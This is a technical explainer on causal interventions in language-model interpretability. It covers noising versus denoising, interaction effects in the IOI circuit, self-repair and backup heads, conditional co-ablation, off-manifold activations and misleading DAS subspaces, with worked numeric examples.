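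In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that activation patching identifies only a sufficient means of controlling a behaviour, although researchers often describe the result as "the" mechanism. That description implies that the components are necessary and that no other route exists. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as the claim that ablating the components would have changed the output for a particular input. To support that claim, a researcher has to specify what stays fixed during the ablation. Uniqueness needs separate evidence, because other components may be able to produce the same behaviour.

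The point about uniqueness is convincing. Necessity seems easier to establish than Joshi and colleagues suggest, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the components ablated. Once the researcher has chosen a replacement value and decided what to hold fixed, the claim about that prompt is either true or false. Joshi and colleagues also recommend testing both noising and denoising as a practical step. Even "sufficient" seems too strong for the evidence they describe, which is only that an intervention changes the average output. An experiment that breaks a behaviour meets that condition as well as one that restores it.

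### Four runs and an interaction

If noising and denoising test the same dependence against different backgrounds, the difference between their results measures how much the background matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define this difference using four runs. $Y(r, h)$ is the model's score, where $h$ is the component's activation and $r$ is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, $r$ includes the residual stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Each of $r$ and $h$ is either 1 (clean) or 0 (corrupted), which gives the four runs.

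| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean | $Y(1,1)$ |
| Noised: clean run, corrupted component | $Y(1,0)$ |
| Denoised: corrupted run, clean component | $Y(0,1)$ |
| Corrupted | $Y(0,0)$ |

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PIE} &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\\
\text{NIE} &= Y(1,1) - Y(1,0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The interaction, INT, is what remains after subtracting PIE from NIE:

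$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

These names come from causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes. (Usage varies. Pearl originally gave the name "natural indirect effect" to the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure.)

The equation holds for any network because it follows from the definitions. An AND gate has a PIE of 0, an NIE of 1 and an INT of +1, while an OR gate has a PIE of 1, an NIE of 0 and an INT of −1.

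INT is zero if the component's effect and the effect of everything else simply add up. If $Y(r,h) = f(r) + g(h)$, then

$$\text{NIE} = [f(1) + g(1)] - [f(1) + g(0)] = g(1) - g(0),$$

and PIE gives the same result with $f(0)$ in place of $f(1)$. The background cancels out of both.

In a transformer, the component's output and the rest do add up in the residual stream, but the later layers then apply a nonlinear function to the sum. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

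$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B ,$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the later computation, averaged over the region that the four runs span. Second derivatives measure how sharply a function curves. The interaction is therefore small if either change is small or if the later layers are nearly linear in that region.

The sign depends on which way the neuron's response curve bends. The curve bends upwards if the neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. An example is $\max(0, r + h - 1)$, which is an AND gate when the inputs are 0 or 1. If the output levels off instead, the curve bends downwards. With the same inputs, $\min(1, r + h)$ is an OR gate, like Mueller's example of a neuron close to its maximum.

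Some models that researchers use to test their methods have almost no interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that the compiler Tracr built from human-written programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. A method's success on such models is therefore limited evidence that it will work on trained ones.

### How far the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average NIE and by its average PIE, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, where a value of 1 means identical rankings.

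| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

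They attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. Changing one word from singular to plural shifts the activations only slightly, which limits the interaction, whereas replacing all the names shifts them more.

Symmetry could also produce the high correlations. Consider a pair of prompts such as "key" and "keys", where each has its own right answer. Noising with "key" as the clean prompt puts the plural activation into the singular run. Denoising with "keys" as the clean prompt creates the same run and compares it with the same baseline. Swapping the prompts' roles therefore swaps NIE and PIE and reverses the sign of INT. If a dataset contains such pairs equally often in both orders, the average NIE and average PIE must match, however strong the interactions are on individual prompts. A correlation of 0.996 on such data would not be evidence that the heads act independently.

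### Reading the interaction in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, replacing all the names in the corrupted prompt of each pair. The table gives results, in units of logit difference, for one or two heads from each group in the circuit.

| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
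| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Putting the clean output of head 9.9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Putting its corrupted output into a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which places it twelfth. The head supplies "Mary" effectively when nothing else does, but the clean run hardly depends on it. For head 9.6, putting the clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference, but so does putting the corrupted output into a clean run.

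All three name movers have a negative interaction, and so do the four backup heads that behave most like them. This doesn't prove that these heads stand in for one another, and a direct test supports that reading for only some heads. Ablating the name movers leaves the noising effect of three of the four backups, including 10.10, almost unchanged. But it raises the noising effect of head 10.2, a backup with an interaction of only −0.074, from 0.05 to 0.31. A head's INT combines its interactions with everything that bypasses it, so it can't be used to identify a particular partner.

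The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern, with a PIE near zero and a positive interaction. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so the name movers can't copy the right answer even if these heads give them a perfect position signal. The signal and the names form an AND gate, which denoising one head at a time can't detect. Noising can miss these heads too. Head 5.5 ranks second when the corrupted prompt changes all the names, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 when it only exchanges the two names. This may be because exchanging the names throughout a sentence leaves the repeated name in the same place, so these heads' activations differ little between the two prompts.

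The S-inhibition heads, which use the position signal, have a similar profile. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies the signal. In every pair, ablating one head reduced the effect of ablating the other, as expected if the S-inhibition head depends on the other head's output.

The negative name movers also have a positive interaction, but for them it means they do less harm in a clean run than in a corrupted one. Their harm depends partly on the S-inhibition heads. Without head 8.6, the noising effect of head 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. A positive sign can therefore reflect a helpful head that needs others or a harmful head that others hold back, and the labels AND and OR don't cover both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs because earlier work had already established what each group of heads does. In a less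 familiar circuit, INT alone wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

### Ablating everything hurts less than ablating the circuit

Components that are ablated together can also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their outputs from the corrupted prompts, which lowered the average logit difference by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The larger ablation caused a smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

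If the effects were additive, ablating the circuit and the other 118 heads together would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The measured drop is about 2.5 smaller because the other heads change from helpful to harmful when the circuit is ablated. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone.

The likely reason is that ablating only the circuit leaves the model with conflicting information. The 118 other heads still process a sentence in which John appears twice, and without the circuit they push the model towards "John". A fall of 4.75 from Wang and colleagues' average of 3.56 would make the model prefer the wrong name. Replacing all the heads also removes that push, leaving the model closer to having no preference.

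Ablating components together can also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the two separate drops combined. Researchers can't predict such results from single ablations, and they can rarely test every combination. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets.

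### Sufficient in every combination

Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for the parts they call important. Every subset of the network that contains those parts should be sufficient to produce the original output, so removing any combination of the unimportant parts should leave the output unchanged.

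The two standards can disagree when the effects of different parts cancel. Suppose one part raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the usual check would class both as unimportant. The stricter standard counts both as important, because removing either one alone changes the logit by 3. The IOI ablations show a similar problem in a real model, where the effect of removing one group of heads depended on whether another group was still working.

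Bushnaq and colleagues apply this standard to a network's weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces that together approximate the original, and train a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each token. In a language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces were in use overall, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. They could not test every subset of the unimportant pieces, so they removed pieces at random, wholly or partly, and also searched for the combinations whose removal did the most harm.

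Random removal raised the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached about 27% of the way through training. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for harmful combinations and 25.3 after 160 steps, so in some combinations the pieces that the method had marked as important were far from sufficient. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition must withstand every such combination, which leaves open how many it must withstand.

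## Compensation after an ablation

After an ablation, later components may change their outputs in a way that partly makes up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head adds nothing. If the later head adds 2 once the first is ablated, the logit difference falls by only 1. This drop of 1 correctly measures how much worse the model does without the first head, but it understates the 3 that the head contributed in the intact network.

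### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers in the IOI circuit. They mean-ablated the three they had found, all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that write directly to the output, and called the eight strongest new ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy "John".

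A faithful circuit can still omit backup heads, so "Interpretability in the Wild" also tests whether the circuit and the full model still match after the same heads are removed from both. They matched for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even with eight backup heads included, the circuit didn't fully account for the model's behavior when heads were removed.

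Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had trained GPT-2 small to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, to compare each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

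McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after an ablation.

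Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs that opposed the answer less, not from other attention layers that supported it more.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why this distinction matters. A component outputs $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the result is $x + f$. With erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so the result is 0 whether or not the first component works. With a true backup, $f$ is 0 while the first component works and $u$ when it fails, so the result is always $u$. Ablating the first component doesn't change the result in either case, but its output reached the end of the network only in the backup case.

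### Less to suppress

The negative name movers in IOI work like those MLPs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

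Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head suppresses only what earlier components predict. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured the change in each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

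The backup name movers respond through a different mechanism. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so they attend to it more after the ablation. Removing the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit hardly changed most backup heads' behaviour, so the signal that reduces their attention must lie mainly in the rest of that output. They therefore don't seem to respond by detecting whether the model already predicts "Mary".

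### Partial, noisy and partly a matter of scale

These studies covered narrow tasks or ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text, in models from several families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

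where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

On a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, many attention heads, especially in later layers, had a smaller effect when ablated than their direct effect would suggest. This compensation was usually incomplete on average, and it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was close to zero, and on others the model did better without the head than with it. Some heads with a large direct effect showed no clear relation between that effect and the damage from ablation.

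Part of the repair came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. This step divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If no other component follows the head, the change in the logit is

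$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation reduces the residual stream's norm enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component replaced it.

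How often the stream becomes shorter depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, resample ablation of that head shortened the stream on 91%, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Across models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they capped the share at 0 and 100% on each token to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

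Another part came from a few neurons that normally work against the head's output and do so less after the ablation. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the most active of these made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

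### Finding backups by ablating twice

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant component, so a search that ablates one component at a time will miss it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for components whose effect grows when others are missing. The researcher first chooses a primary set $\mathcal{S}$, such as the three name movers. If $z_M$ denotes the model's logits after ablating a set $M$, the score of a candidate $u$ is

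$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

The first term is the size of $u$'s effect after the primary set is ablated, and the second is the size of that effect in the intact model. The measure $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token, then averaged over prompts and positions.

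The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate the primary set and save the new logits.
3. For each candidate, ablate it alone, then ablate it together with the primary set.
4. Subtract the two effect sizes and rank the candidates by the growth.

A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. The method needs a primary set, but not a list of known backups or a definition of the right answer.

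Gong and colleagues tested it on 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, including the eight backup name movers. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Best score computed on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
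| Growth, with rescaling held fixed | 0.983 |
| Growth after removing other sets of three heads | 0.40 |

The sets of heads in the last row came from similar depths to the name movers and did about as much damage when ablated, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to how badly the model is disturbed. Rescaling can't explain the result either, since the ranking improved when Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed.

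This success is not fully independent confirmation, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their influence on the output after the same intervention, removing the name movers. The score also measures only the size of an effect, so a head that becomes more harmful would rank as high as one that becomes more helpful by the same amount.

A further experiment addresses both concerns. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, which lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, then held other heads at their intact outputs so that they couldn't respond to the ablation. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, about tripling the total drop. Holding the method's own top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27, though this figure varied widely between runs. The selected heads therefore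 account for much of the repair.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests, covering four kinds of primary set, Gong and colleagues compared the growth scores with the repair they measured by holding heads fixed. The two agreed in direction in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for continuing repeated text improved it more than adding random heads did. In three of the eight, adding the model's next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well.

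### Counterweights

Conditional co-ablation compares only the states with and without the primary set, so it can't show whether a backup switches on at a threshold or responds gradually. To find out, Ahmad and colleagues varied the disturbance in steps in their four models that judge whether statements are true. The models come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted, and they kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, about 480 to 600 per model.

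In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these the core. They moved the core's activation from its own value ($\lambda = 1$) through the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to its value on the partner statement ($\lambda = -1$), using the dose scale. At each dose they measured how much a later direction contributed. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, under a matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin in favour of the correct verdict disappeared. They found that this contribution roughly follows a straight line,

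$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a relay if $\gamma$ is positive, because it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative, because its contribution rises as the core's signal fades.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma has a $\gamma$ of −0.73 and an average "own" of −0.22. According to the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.94 in the intact model and by 0.22 when the core is at the midpoint, but raises it by 0.51 after a full swap of the core. Someone who compared only the intact and swapped states would see its effect change sign and might conclude that the damage had recruited the neuron.

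Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1, then tested them at ±½, where they explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the coupling exists in the trained network before any intervention.

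They conclude that an ablation causes compensation by releasing opposition that was already present in the network, not by switching on a mechanism. This would also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because a deletion changes the activation by a different amount on every prompt.

The experiment is better evidence for a gradual response than for standing opposition, because a direction can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. If "own" were 0.5 and $\gamma$ were −0.5, the direction would contribute nothing at $\lambda = 1$, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 after a full swap. It would fit the law exactly, but most people would still call it a backup.

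Ahmad and colleagues certify the law only between the core's two natural values. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line predicted the results at those doses better than a straight one, so the evidence for a smooth response is stronger than the evidence for a linear one. The researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the share of counterweights may not be typical. The main experiment covers only one task, measured at one token.

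Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on IOI, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the magnitude of the next largest, while two of the backup name movers hardly responded. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

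### Artifact or mechanism?

Rescaling is the part of self-repair that is most clearly an artifact of ablation, because it results from shortening the residual stream vector and would happen whatever the head's function. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the scale fixed during an ablation, or avoiding zero ablation. They add that more of what looks like self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state that no input produces.

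Head 10.7 works the same way before and after the ablation, and its suppression weakens only because its input changes. "Repair" is a misleading name for this, because the head was already cancelling part of the name movers' contribution before the ablation. If one head adds 3 to a logit and a later head responds by subtracting 2, the pair adds 1. Ablating the first head correctly shows a loss of 1, while its direct effect of 3 overstates how much it raised the logit.

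Backup heads are the case in which ablation does understate a component's work. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it also removes the signal that the task still needs doing. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names, which supports this explanation. The explanation can't be general, since induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have such backups.

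A researcher who wants to know what a head did in the intact run can ablate it while holding later components at their intact values. This prevents compensation, but it also removes all of the head's legitimate effects through those components. For a previous-token head, which matters only through later heads, the measured effect would be close to zero. Holding only the suspected backups fixed, as Gong and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires knowing which components are backups.

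### Sudden and lasting damage in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they silence part of a brain. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes cases in which suddenly inactivating a motor or sensory area severely impairs an animal's behaviour, while animals with a permanent lesion of the same area are unaffected or recover within days. In songbirds, Otchy and colleagues (2015) traced this impairment to a downstream area whose activity the inactivation had disturbed. The behaviour returned once that area had readjusted.

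An animal may recover from a lesion because the damaged area was never directly involved in the behavior, or because another area has compensated. If sudden inactivation impairs the behavior, the area may produce it directly, or other areas may merely depend on its normal input. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* cites Otchy and colleagues' warning that such side effects can confound conclusions about what an area does.

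Removing two areas together can help reveal compensation. *Methods matter* reports that an animal that permanently loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus has only temporary difficulty with rapid eye movements, but the difficulty persists if it loses both. Conditional co-ablation follows the same reasoning.

Ablating part of a trained network resembles sudden inactivation of a brain area more than a lasting lesion, because the weights stay fixed and the network cannot recover over time. Self-repair happens within a single run, so its closest parallel in the brain is the immediate reaction of other neurons. In monkeys, *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* found that neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres changed their activity as soon as inactivation of the primary motor cortex began to impair movement.

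An ablation can also overstate a component's role, as in the songbird case, by disturbing later components that would work well without it if they had time to adjust. A researcher could test for this in a neural network by training it briefly after the ablation and seeing whether the behaviour returns, although it might return because the training built a new mechanism.

### Transplantation meets the same response

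Compensation also occurs after transplantation, and much of the evidence for self-repair comes from transplantation experiments. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation, which is a form of transplantation, as did Rushing and Nanda. In the experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, a full swap is an ordinary transplantation from a matched donor. The counterweights responded twice as strongly to the full swap as to the midpoint, as the straight line predicts. After the full swap, many of them pushed the output toward the original verdict, against the transplanted signal.

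A proportional response is also hard to notice. If later components offset 40% of any change to the core, the effects of a midpoint ablation and a full swap both shrink by 40%, and the ablation's effect is still half the swap's. The two methods would then agree, but both would understate the core's direct contribution.

Matched transplants largely avoid the rescaling problem because they insert a vector of about the usual size instead of removing one. In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 0.6% of the later directions' response to a full swap. Denoising also avoids one form of masking by backups. It supplies a signal that the corrupted run lacks, so there is no loss for a backup to conceal. This helps explain why name mover 9.9 looks much stronger under denoising than under noising. But head 10.7 can still suppress the "Mary" that the transplant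 brings in. To measure how much of a transplant's effect such heads remove, a researcher can repeat the transplant while holding those heads at their values in the receiving run.

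## Activations the network would never produce

Rushing and Nanda suspected that some self-repair is a side effect of putting a model in a state that no input produces. This worry also applies to the main results of ablation and transplantation, because a network's response to an artificial state may be a poor guide to how it handles real prompts.

The manifold is the region of activation space that the network reaches on natural inputs. An activation is off-manifold if it lies outside this region, either because a value is out of range or because its values never occur together. An unnatural combination is harder to spot than an out-of-range value, because each value in it can be ordinary. Suppose an activation has two features, and natural inputs always keep it within a distance of 1 from zero. If the donor's activation is (1, 0) and the receiver's is (0, 1), transplanting the first feature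 gives the receiver (1, 1). Natural inputs can produce a 1 in either feature, but never in both, because (1, 1) lies 1.41 from zero.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping single coordinates between enough pairs of natural activations will produce some results outside the region that natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Such a box contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take, so swaps cannot leave it.

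Most common interventions run this risk:

- Zero ablation inserts a value that the component may never take.
- Mean ablation inserts an average of real values, which may fall in a gap between them.
- Steering adds a direction to the activation, often at many times its natural size. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.
- Swapping one direction or subspace can create an unnatural combination within the activation, as in the two-feature example.
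- Transplanting a whole component inserts a real activation, but its surroundings stay on the receiver's prompt, as when name mover 9.9's signal for "Mary" enters the run about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

Transplanting the whole residual stream at every token avoids the mismatch but only reproduces the donor's run. It is therefore hard to isolate a component without creating some unnatural activations.

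### An objection in three steps

The objection to both methods is that they put the network in an unnatural state, and later components respond to that state through routes they don't use on natural inputs. The result therefore wouldn't describe the network's natural mechanism.

Interventions usually do produce activations that differ from natural ones. Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes of input, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces. They used the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

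The second step doesn't follow from the first, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $n$ with $Wn = 0$, then

$$W(h + n) = Wh + Wn = Wh .$$

The null space of $W$ is the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero. Adding any of these vectors to an activation, however large, doesn't affect the rest of the computation. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a feature and the intervention changes only its size.

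In other cases the second step is right. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that receives four numbers and has three hidden units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The score is the sum of the three units. The network answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

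| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The addition changes the answer to A for both kinds of B. For the first kind, it works through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural input, so its success is no evidence of how the network normally recognises A. For the second kind, no input produces the resulting state either, but the addition works through $u_1$, which natural A inputs also use.

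A hidden route may also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and an extra input from elsewhere. After the intervention on the first kind of B, the network still answers A when the extra input is below 0.75, but answers C when it is above that. Without the intervention, the network answers C only when the extra input exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

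### A direction that works for the wrong reason

The variables a network uses may correspond to directions in activation space instead of whole components, so researchers also search for directions to transplant. A standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher starts with a variable that the network might compute, such as whether the repeated name in an IOI prompt came first or second. They then choose a component and swap its activation along a single direction $v$ of length 1. If $a_d$ and $a_r$ are the donor's and receiver's activations, the new activation is

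$$a' = a_r + \big((a_d - a_r)\cdot v\big)\,v .$$

With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts $v$ until the swap makes the model answer as if the variable had the donor's value. The researcher then tests the direction on new prompts and measures the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of those prompts on which the model gives the expected answer. DAS can also search for subspaces with several dimensions.

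Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can succeed in a component that plays no part in the task. It needs two directions at right angles. The first, $v_{\text{ignored}}$, differs between the donor and receiver, but later layers don't read it. The second, $v_{\text{dormant}}$, would change the answer if it varied, but it has the same value on both prompts. Swapping either direction alone does nothing. Now let

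$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{ignored}} + v_{\text{dormant}}),$$

and let $D$ be the difference between donor and receiver along the ignored direction. The swap gives

$$a' = a_r + \tfrac{D}{2}\,v_{\text{ignored}} + \tfrac{D}{2}\,v_{\text{dormant}} .$$

Later layers discard the middle term but respond to the last one, so the transplant has its effect through the dormant direction, even though the information about the donor comes from the ignored direction.

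Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden activations are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. $h_1$ has no effect on the output. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0 when the network runs normally. Here the receiver has $x = 1$ and the donor has $x = 5$.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
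|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Receiver, with $h_3$ swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Receiver, swapped along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps produce the donor's answer. The second does so by setting $h_2$, which is 0 on every input, to 2. It leaves $h_3$, which normally carries the signal, at the receiver's value.

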